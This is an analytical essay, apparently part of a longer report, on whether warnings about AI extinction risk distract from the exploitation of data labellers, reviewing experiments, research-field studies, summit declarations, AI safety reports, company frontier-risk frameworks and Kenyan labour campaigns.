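Williams and colleagues also objected to stories about fully autonomous machines because they hide the people whose work goes into the product, an objection Bender and Hanna later made too. The stories would do this harm even if the public had unlimited attention.

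Williams and colleagues also criticised AI ethics, where researchers had mostly worked on bias, transparency and fairness, and wanted the field to put exploited labour at the centre. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites their essay and blames enthusiasm about AI as well as fear of it. It argues that some people predict an AI crisis and others praise AI as a messiah, while the media hardly ever discuss the human decisions behind it.

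In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose largest listed donor was Elon Musk's foundation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", and the paper's listed authors objected. Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

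Mitchell, Bender, Gebru and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major published a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March. Their list of present dangers, reprinted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, began with "worker exploitation and massive data theft" and went on to synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but thought that fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. In the statement's summary, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing "exploitative labor practices". Their 2021 paper had left labelling work out of its list of harms.

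In their reply, they also called the letter's philosophy, longtermism, "a dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI systems in use today, as quoted in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023).

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this attack in a 2024 paper on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the abstract, given in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and of benefiting humanity helps the systems' makers "to evade accountability". This accusation is more serious than distraction because it implies that people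 gain from the neglect. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also object to the idea of a "safe" system whose uses nobody has defined.

Ahmed (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, restates the case and adds that fear of an apocalypse has made believers want to be the first to build powerful AI, rather than stopping them from building it. Ahmed also argues that anti-Blackness is itself catastrophic, which would mean the safety camp has overlooked a catastrophe that is already happening.

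### Attention and moral weight

The reply to the pause letter combines two claims. The first is that newspapers, funders and lawmakers would have done more about present harms if people had said less about extinction. The second is the moral claim that longtermism gives too little weight to people suffering now. Either could be true without the other, because warnings of extinction could draw attention away from data workers even if everyone who issued them cared about those workers, and longtermists could have the wrong values without anyone listening to them.

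The moral claim is clearest in the longtermists' arithmetic, which multiplies small reductions in the risk of extinction by huge numbers of future people. By this arithmetic, even a tiny reduction would matter more than everything that happened to three dozen labellers in Nairobi. In a conversation with Torres that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled hearing such an argument more than ten years earlier and finding it ridiculous.

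In the same conversation, Torres described a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the choice is between one person suffering fifty years of torture and an unimaginably large number of people each briefly feeling an eyelash in their eye. Someone who adds up the discomfort should choose the torture. Building ChatGPT's filter involved a milder version of this choice, since it spared millions of users a little unpleasantness but made a few dozen labellers suffer much more. But a company can make that choice without considering the distant future, so longtermism is not needed to explain how the labellers were treated.

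A longtermist could answer that a worker in Nairobi counts exactly as much as anyone born a thousand years from now, and that the worker's interests are outweighed only because future people would be far more numerous. The moral claim is much weaker against people who expect a catastrophe within their own lifetimes, because the catastrophe would kill the labellers as well. Torres, a former longtermist, also acknowledges that effective altruists and longtermists need not be utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce.

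Even someone who accepts the arithmetic for prioritising extinction has little reason to tolerate bad conditions for data workers. Doubling the pay of the OpenAI labellers for five months would have cost about $43,000, too little to make much difference to budgets for preventing extinction.

### Status, demons and possible allies

A writer who fears extinction from AI disputes the claim that such warnings draw attention away from workers. The writer argues that nobody complains that talk of police incompetence distracts from police corruption. Newspapers have no fixed quota of stories about the police, and a scandal about incompetence may make readers more interested in corruption. Coverage of extinction and exploitation could likewise increase together, while unrelated news gets less coverage.

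The writer concludes that the quarrel is really about status. Anyone who supports action against extinction implies that people like Yudkowsky were right and people like Gebru were wrong, so the public may trust Yudkowsky's side more and Gebru's less on other subjects. Similarly, an American might complain that sending troops to fight drug cartels distracts from treating addiction, and this sounds natural because people who want the troops tend to oppose people who want the treatment. The writer advises the safety camp never to argue for work on extinction *instead of* work on present harms.

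A reader objected that the analogy assumes both problems are real. The reader compared someone who finds AI extinction absurd to a police reformer whom reporters keep asking about officers possessed by demons. The reformer can reasonably call demons a distraction without wanting anyone's status. Another reader pointed out that many reporters cover a fixed subject, so a technology reporter who writes about extinction may drop another technology story.

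The status theory also explains better than a shortage of headlines how warnings of extinction could draw attention away from data workers. Gebru is one of the few prominent people in this dispute who regularly speak up for them. If an editor or a committee invites Yudkowsky in her place, the workers lose an advocate, even though nobody has decided that they matter less.

Others think the camps are natural allies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that claims of one worry crowding out another are sometimes true, but concludes that "in general one should assume such claims are false". The reaction to the pause letter partly supports this, since it led a computer games magazine to print a complaint about exploited workers. But alliances have limits, because some safety researchers have favoured having only a few advanced developers, to slow the race between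 them, and critics of corporate power have good reason to object.

The word "distraction" also assumes that extinction is not an actual risk, which is what the camps disagree about. *Big bang, low bar* takes issue with a 2023 editorial in Nature that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss "actual risks". If extinction is an actual risk, some loss of attention to other problems might be justified, just as a hospital may postpone routine operations during an epidemic.

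### What people worry about after reading the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test of the attention claim. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

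Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be. This is how the existential headlines changed the ratings:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change in points | Statistically significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
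| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction allows for the number of hypotheses, since 69 tests would produce three or four false positives by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the only result here that favours the distraction argument. It just missed significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, and did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

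Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about news coverage. The distraction argument is mostly that readers lose stories about labellers when newspapers print stories about extinction instead, and the study measured only the effect of reading about extinction. A survey taken minutes after someone reads a headline also cannot show what editors commission or what lawmakers have time for. The researchers' conclusion does not rule out these effects. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's press release that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

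The paper does not discuss data workers either. The immediate harms it names include bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses. Job losses affect the people AI replaces, and someone can be very worried about these losses without having heard of the people who label AI training data.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They report that concern rises when messages describe nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. One reason they give is that people cannot easily connect extinction to their own lives. People in rich countries may also find it hard to connect a labeller in Nairobi to their own lives, so those who ignore warnings of extinction might prefer to hear about their own jobs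 rather than the labeller's.

A participant in an AI safety course ran a much smaller test, with 82 people. Those who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about AI bias than the others, and they supported policies against bias somewhat more. People who worried about AI safety tended to worry about bias too, though the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The questions were about bias rather than data work. If the participant split the sample evenly, each group had only 41 people, so the survey could probably have detected only a fairly large drop in concern.

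### Searches, followers and grants

Another test looked at behaviour instead of stated opinions. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the safety camp compared five kinds of evidence from before and after that spring's surge of interest in extinction. The surge began with the pause letter and continued in May, when leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority.

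The most detailed evidence came from Google searches for 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms, none of which concerned data workers. The researcher estimated how searches for each one changed when searches about existential risk rose, allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Interest in Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose. Interest in copyright fell, and interest in "AI ethics" fell very slightly. The researcher mentioned copyright as a possible exception but did not discuss the fall for AI ethics. The estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was false.

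The other four kinds of evidence were mixed:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were on subjects related to existential risk.
- **Followers.** Several well-known critics, including Bender, gained followers on Twitter faster during the surge.
- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021. Ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.
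- **Environmentalism.** Some people reject the distraction argument on the grounds that environmentalists rarely accuse those who fear climate catastrophe of distracting from problems such as habitat loss. The researcher was less sure, because the few people who care only about such present problems do grumble that climate change absorbs all the attention.

The DAIR grant is the one most closely connected to data workers, because the people who wrote the Noema essay worked at DAIR. Ford's support rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction had left such groups without money, though the grant was for DAIR as a whole and foundations can take months to change what they fund.

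None of the five indicators measured attention to data workers directly, but other events in 2023 give some idea of it. The first long profile of Richard Mathenge, who had led one of the OpenAI teams at Sama, appeared in May, and the Wall Street Journal's podcast about his colleagues followed in July. In September, with AI executives about to appear in Congress, American lawmakers wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about "underpaid, overworked data workers", according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023). Data workers evidently received some attention while extinction was in the news, but these examples cannot show how much more coverage they would have had without the extinction warnings. A count of news stories about data workers before, during and after the surge would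 be a better test, and none of these studies includes one.

### How far apart the camps are

If the camps worked together closely, safety researchers would be more likely to hear about labour conditions from colleagues. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers from the two camps write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by counting keywords in the author's papers, then linked co-authors. They excluded authors with only one paper in the collection.

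Their main figure is that 83.1% of collaborations, counted as links between co-authors, stay within one camp. It does not measure how many researchers work only with their own side, or whom researchers read or cite.

The figure also seems to ignore the middle ground. Mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. Yet Roytburg and Miller's other results add up to 83.1% only if every link joins a safety author or an ethics author to another of the two. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links were within their own camp. For every 100 links between the camps, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

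(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This rules out a separate group for authors between the two camps, so Roytburg and Miller either excluded them from the calculation or counted each one in the nearer camp.

If authors chose co-authors without regard to camp, about half of these links would be within a camp, so the separation is real. It looks smaller on another of the study's measures, the share of safety–ethics author pairs connected by a chain of up to five co-author links. That share was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were shuffled at random. Many researchers also publish on the subjects of both camps.

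### Labour in each camp's papers

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied what the camps write about. They gathered 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two researchers read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to up to three categories of risk, and did the same for remedies.

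Few papers in the ethics collection are about labour. Abuse of crowd workers and data workers, a category that gives the human cost of RLHF as its example, has 16 papers, or less than 1% of the collection, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. Among the remedies, 59 papers are about labour and crowd-work conditions.

The safety list has no category for labour, although 78 papers concern training with human or AI feedback. The closest category, with 32 papers on noisy or corrupted labels, covers whether the labels are right rather than how the labellers are treated. Another category, with three papers, covers AI consciousness, morality and welfare.

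Safety researchers may have written about labour despite the missing category. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper, for example, has a long appendix on its workers' pay and welfare, which someone reading only titles and abstracts could easily miss. The ethics collection is also incomplete, because it omits journals and other conferences where researchers might publish studies of labour.

Even so, the low count at ethics conferences counts against the distraction argument. These conferences began in 2018, years before the pause letter, and their papers were overwhelmingly about present harms. If fear of extinction were the main reason researchers neglected data workers, those workers should have featured much more prominently there. The field paid far more attention to bias. Williams and colleagues' complaint about their own camp therefore has better support than their complaint about talk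 of sentient machines.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two camps work together on problems they share, without first settling their philosophical differences. The most striking overlap they found was in methods for learning what people value and prefer. Many of these methods need people to answer questions or compare a model's outputs, so researchers from both camps could start by reporting what they paid those people and how the work affected them.

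## Whether data workers appear in policy on the most dangerous AI risks

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have published documents about frontier risk, meaning severe risk from the most capable models, such as loss of human control or help with making weapons. Data workers hardly appear in them. Several of the documents discuss labour, but they usually cover the jobs that AI might eliminate rather than the conditions of people who label data or the welfare of people who test dangerous models. A government can deal thoroughly with job losses, for example by retraining accountants whom chatbots have replaced, without helping testers or labellers in Nairobi.

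### The summit declarations

International summits on AI safety began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. None of the four leaders' declarations contains the terms "annotator", "labeller", "data worker", "crowd worker", "ghost work" or "content moderator", or describes such work in other words.

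At Bletchley, the governments mentioned employment only in a list of areas where people already use AI. They were most worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also called for AI to be designed, developed and used safely, and for human rights to be protected. Labelling is part of development, so an advocate could argue that the declaration already covers labellers. But the governments agreed on next steps for shared science, testing and openness from companies, none of which would have changed labellers' daily work.

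Rowe (2023) reported in the Guardian article *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* that much of the world's labelling takes place in east Africa, India and the Philippines. Kenya, India and the Philippines were all represented at Bletchley, but their governments may have had reasons not to raise the subject. Karen Hao found that Kenya's government wanted foreign investment, and a government that complains about the outsourcing industry risks losing the industry's jobs to a cheaper country.

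Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024), and none of those three was among them. The leaders promised to bridge "AI and digital divides between and within countries", but did not mention employment.

The Paris summit came closest to addressing data workers. In the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission made the future of work one of their priorities. They backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, and hoped people would use AI to improve "working conditions". But they meant conditions in workplaces that adopt AI, not those that produce its training data. Kenya and India signed, while the United States and Britain did not.

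The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) had the widest support, with 87 countries among its endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China, India, Kenya and the Philippines. In its passage on people, the governments took note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a "playbook on AI workforce development". The passage is about the skills people need in an economy that uses AI, although someone could read "AI workforce" to include labellers.

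None of the four declarations covers the conditions of data workers. Declarations this short are poor evidence of what delegates discussed, but better evidence of what governments were willing to sign.

### The ghost-work paragraph

The Bletchley summit led to a series of scientific reports on AI risk, which mentioned data workers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a paragraph on "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind technology products. It noted that demand for human feedback had increased reliance on such work, much of it in low-wage countries, and warned that workers might face graphic content, erratic schedules and heavy workloads.

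The full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, has the clearest discussion of data workers in any of these texts. It acknowledges that the work could provide opportunities for people in poorer countries, but also describes precarious contracts with few protections, and platforms that move from one country to another in search of cheaper labour. Unlike the interim paragraph, it also says that exposure to graphic content "can lead to PTSD and other mental trauma". A search for only "data worker" would miss this passage, which again uses the term "ghost work".

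The paragraph is in a section on the "AI R&D divide", the gap between the few countries that develop advanced AI and the many that do not. The section's discussion of solutions therefore covers computing power, electricity grids, digital skills and the movement of talented researchers, but not pay, exposure limits or medical care for the workers just described. One of its examples of investment is a $1 billion Microsoft initiative in Kenya that includes a data centre campus, which could help Kenyan developers but would not provide therapy for traumatised labellers.

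*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) no longer includes this section. After what they call extensive consultation, the writers narrowed the report to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They list bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as subjects that were in the 2025 edition but are now left out. The contents page has no chapter on the R&D divide either. The only two chapters on "systemic" risks cover labour-market impacts, kept from the 2025 edition, and human autonomy.

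The new definition explains why the report kept job losses and dropped ghost work. More capable models can replace more people, but a labeller's distress depends on the texts, the hours and the employer. The Kenyans who labelled for OpenAI in 2021 were working on a filter for models that are very weak by today's standards. Bengio and colleagues can therefore defend the narrower scope as consistent. They also say they want to complement broader assessments, such as that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI, which would be a more natural place for ghost work. But the 2026 edition no longer has the section that gave these workers a paragraph in the world's main report on AI safety, and a passing mention in another chapter would not make up for that loss.

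Poorer countries were not absent this time either. Kenya, India, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all had seats on the report's advisory panel.

### Company frameworks and the rules they answer to

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons, misaligned systems in positions of trust, and AI that can automate research. The policy treats contractors as a possible threat. For the most capable systems, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with a model, so that no insider can use it to cause a catastrophe.

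Anthropic says in the policy that it wants to keep the document focused on catastrophic risks and that it deals with other concerns elsewhere. On its Transparency Hub, a website about its practices, Anthropic says that suppliers must follow a Vendor Code of Conduct with requirements on "labor and human rights" and apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. These standards could cover data workers several contracts away from Anthropic, which matters because the industry has long supply chains. The hub lists the code under supply-chain security, within a section on cybersecurity and privacy, and does not reproduce the code's requirements.

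OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm, starting with biology and chemistry. It opens with the same mission that OpenAI's spokesperson quoted to TIME when asked about the Kenyan labellers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), used by Google DeepMind, similarly covers severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and leaves the rest to Google's other policies on responsible AI, which include DeepMind's living-wage rule.

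Two sets of rules now back the voluntary frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and the European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with both. The framework's risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers much the same four risks. These documents show what the two companies think regulators expect of them, and may not reflect everything the rules contain. But if either company thought it had to report on labellers' conditions as a frontier risk, its framework would probably include them.

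| Text | Main concern | What it contains about work or workers |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | "Employment" as an area where people use AI. No data workers |
| Seoul declaration, 2024 | Cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusion | Nothing on employment or data workers |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Access to AI and its public benefits | Job market, and conditions in workplaces that use AI. No data workers |
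| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Access, growth and trust | Training and reskilling. No data workers |
| Interim scientific report, 2024 | Risks of general-purpose AI | A paragraph on data workers, including graphic content |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Risks of general-purpose AI | A section on the labour market, and a paragraph on data workers that mentions PTSD |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Risks at the frontier of AI's abilities | A chapter on the labour market. No chapter on the R&D divide, where data workers had appeared |
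| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2026 | Weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Contractors as insiders whose access needs limits |
| OpenAI's preparedness framework, 2025 | New risks of severe harm | Data workers' conditions are outside its stated purpose |
| Google's safety framework, 2026 | Severe risks from powerful models | Data workers' conditions are outside its stated purpose |
| SB 53 and the EU code, through OpenAI's compliance document, 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | No risk tier for labour conditions |

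Anthropic's policy includes people who test dangerous models among the company's defences. One goal is for the company's own red team to become better at finding ways round its protections than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. This goal covers the testers' results but not whether the testing harms them.

Job losses get far more attention, and more money, than harm to data workers. In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million for research on how policy can help people through AI's economic effects. Even some people who want AI safety researchers to take labour seriously focus on job losses. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, and cite a 21% fall in job posts for writing and coding after the release of ChatGPT. They want support for displaced workers and royalties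 for people whose creative work companies use as training data. The six risks they list include damage to learning and to creative careers, but not harm to the people who label the data.

### The petition and the letters of 2023

Former labellers had asked for labour protections rather than a place in AI safety policy. In 2023 four people who had worked on OpenAI's texts, including Mophat Okinyi, Richard Mathenge and Alex Kairu, petitioned Kenya's parliament. According to Rowe, they wanted a law to regulate the outsourcing of "harmful and dangerous technology work", and an investigation into how the labour ministry had failed to protect young Kenyans from outsourcing companies. They also wanted existing law to recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. That would have been a large change, because the law would then treat reading about child abuse like handling toxic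 chemicals, so employers would have to limit exposure and might owe compensation.

The ministry and OpenAI declined to comment on the petition. Sama repeated what it had told TIME about counselling. Cori Crider of Foxglove, the legal non-profit supporting the petitioners, did not expect the government to respond soon. She wanted an inquiry into pay and mental health care at every moderation and labelling office in the country.

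Some of the later progress in Kenya has been voluntary. Joan Kinyua, a former data labeller who now leads the Data Labelers Association, helped develop the country's first model contract and code of conduct for AI data workers, according to the programme for her talk, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (Kinyua, 2025). A model contract gives employers who want to behave well a standard to copy, but it does not bind those who choose not to sign, which is why the petitioners had asked for a law.

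That September, American lawmakers led by Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Ed Markey wrote to nine AI companies to demand answers about how the companies treated their data workers. The letter only requested information and could not compel anyone to raise wages. It does not seem to have made the companies much more open in public, since Google's and Anthropic's later reports on their models still did not include data workers' wages.

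Shortly before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and wanted those people to have a say in AI policy. Their examples were mostly of people affected by the use of AI, such as someone dismissed by an algorithm, so a delegate could have agreed with the whole letter without thinking of data labellers. The summit still focused on frontier risk. Governments gave work more attention at the Paris summit fifteen months later, though the letter may have had little to do with that.

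Data workers in Kenya and Germany have also made joint demands of technology companies and policymakers. SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* describes a meeting at which the two Kenyan groups, the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association, compared experiences with German moderators and works council members. They found that they all faced low wages, outsourcing, poor health protection and a lack of recognition.

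### "Safely made"

The most direct attempt to connect data workers to AI safety was a workshop held in Nairobi on 15 and 16 April 2026 by the Global Center on AI Governance and the British consultancy Careful Industries. The Data Labelers Association contributed to the workshop, which explored what different people understand by "AI safety". It was part of a review of the safe adoption of AI supported by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety. The organisers asked participants to imagine safe AI and then list the resources and conditions it would require.

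Their definition of safety started with AI that is "safely made", then covered whether it is safe to deploy, use and maintain. Inoffensive output, protection for users and the prevention of catastrophe all leave out the safety of the people who make the AI. Considering their safety is ordinary in other industries. A ship that passes every inspection at sea is still the product of an unsafe process if welders died building it.

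The organisers presented findings from a forthcoming report on data workers' conditions, produced with the Data Labelers Association. They promised further research on what conditions data workers consider ideal. The workshop's influence on policy will depend on whether anyone who writes frontier-risk texts adopts its definition. The two groups have at least one link, because Qhala, a Kenyan company that contributed to the workshop, had also reviewed the 2026 international report.

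*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) proposes a more technical approach, in which evaluators assess data and moderation labour along with a model's behaviour. They would report who the annotators were and how they worked, using existing standards such as Fairwork's principles and the Partnership on AI's sourcing guidelines. Companies already evaluate each major model before release, so this would set a regular deadline for reporting on labour conditions. But while evaluators can test a model's output without anyone's permission, they need the names of contractors to check working conditions, and companies mostly don't disclose them.

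### What safety policy could add

One argument for including data workers is that unhappy or hurried people produce bad labels, which make AI less safe. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) considers whether AI developers have a selfish reason to improve working conditions, and reports that clear rules and higher pay improve annotators' performance. It notes that mistakes in widely used test data can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Mislabelled examples could also hide a dangerous fault in a frontier model. Anthropic's policy already includes a plan to search for training data that conflicts with its constitution, so the company recognises that bad data can be a safety problem.

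The quality argument supports only the improvements that make labels better. These probably include lower quotas and clearer instructions, but not therapy for someone whose contract ended last year, however much that person needs it. A company that cares only about quality might also replace the labellers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which help to block requests about chemical and biological weapons, are trained on synthetic data that a model generates from written rules. As such safeguards spread, preventing catastrophe depends less on large numbers of human labellers, which weakens the quality argument.

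A better argument is that data workers see things the company needs to know. Crowd workers still attack Anthropic's models and compare their answers, so one of them could be the first to notice a new and dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's employees can report safety concerns through three internal channels, one anonymous, with protection against retaliation. Outsiders can send reports by email or through the bug bounty. But the hub describes the protection as for employees, and a crowd worker who fears losing access to the platform or breaking a confidentiality agreement needs it at least as much.

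The image job at Sama is an example of what such reports can do. If both companies' accounts are true, Sama's staff caught a serious mistake that OpenAI had missed. But the worker who asked OpenAI's researchers about an ambiguous story apparently got no answer.

Frontier safety frameworks also come with reporting and review procedures that promises about labour conditions lack. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and submits it to independent reviewers, but nobody outside the company has published an audit of its wellness standards for crowd workers. If the same reports covered data workers, their treatment would be reviewed regularly. This would require reviewers with different skills, because an expert on bioweapons is not the right person to judge whether a labeller in Manila can refuse a task.

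Leaving data workers out of safety policy could also weaken its legitimacy. The Bletchley governments wanted AI to be safe "for the good of all", and people in Kenya or the Philippines may doubt that aim if the industry's safety work injures their neighbours. This is plausible, and it could matter when a safety treaty needs those countries' support. But their governments have signed declarations that left out data workers, so the safety camp has not yet lost their cooperation over the omission.

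### Where labour law reaches further, and where it stops

One argument for leaving the subject to labour law is that it can be enforced. A worker who is paid less than the minimum wage can go to court, whereas Anthropic describes parts of its policy as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Labour law also protects workers whoever their client is, while frontier frameworks apply to only a handful of developers. The same contractor may label road scans for one company and abusive text for another. A framework that tightens as models become more capable would also suit labellers poorly, because their need for protection does not depend on a model's ability to design a virus.

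For the safety camp, a document that covers both bioweapons and overtime would also be harder to write, check and enforce, and a company could use progress on one subject to distract from failure on the other. Anthropic's wish to keep its policy narrow is therefore reasonable. Laws and contracts with suppliers would better protect most of what labellers have asked for, such as fair pay, limits on exposure and medical care. But protection for contractors who report dangerous behaviour by a model concerns frontier risk, and there is no good reason to leave it out of a frontier policy.

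Labour law is weakest when data work crosses borders. Kenyan law can bind Sama's office in Nairobi much more easily than OpenAI in San Francisco, though OpenAI chose the texts the workers labelled and agreed the price. If Kenya alone raises its standards, clients can move the work to another country. The 2025 international report found that platforms do this.

Many reforms in richer countries try to help platform workers by reclassifying them as employees. *Where does AI come from?* (2025), a study of data work across Europe, Africa and Latin America, concludes that this does not address many of the problems, because data workers are at a disadvantage whatever their legal status when they are cut off from the resources of the leading AI producers. Workers do better where AI companies are based, since they can get better-paid tasks and have other jobs to fall back on. They also do better with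 contractors that negotiate larger or longer contracts. OpenAI's labellers at Sama, for example, had payslips and an employer, but this did not protect them from the material or from the sudden end of the project.

The same problem limits what data workers can expect from the International Labour Organization's platform-work standard of 2026. A platform-work standard is for people who get their tasks through a digital platform, so it should be relevant to someone like Winnie, the Kenyan woman who did RLHF tasks through Remotasks, if her government adopts it. It is much less likely to help people like OpenAI's labellers, who went to an office each day and drew a salary from Sama. They would probably benefit more if Kenya's parliament recognised harmful content as an occupational hazard, as the petitioners asked it to do.
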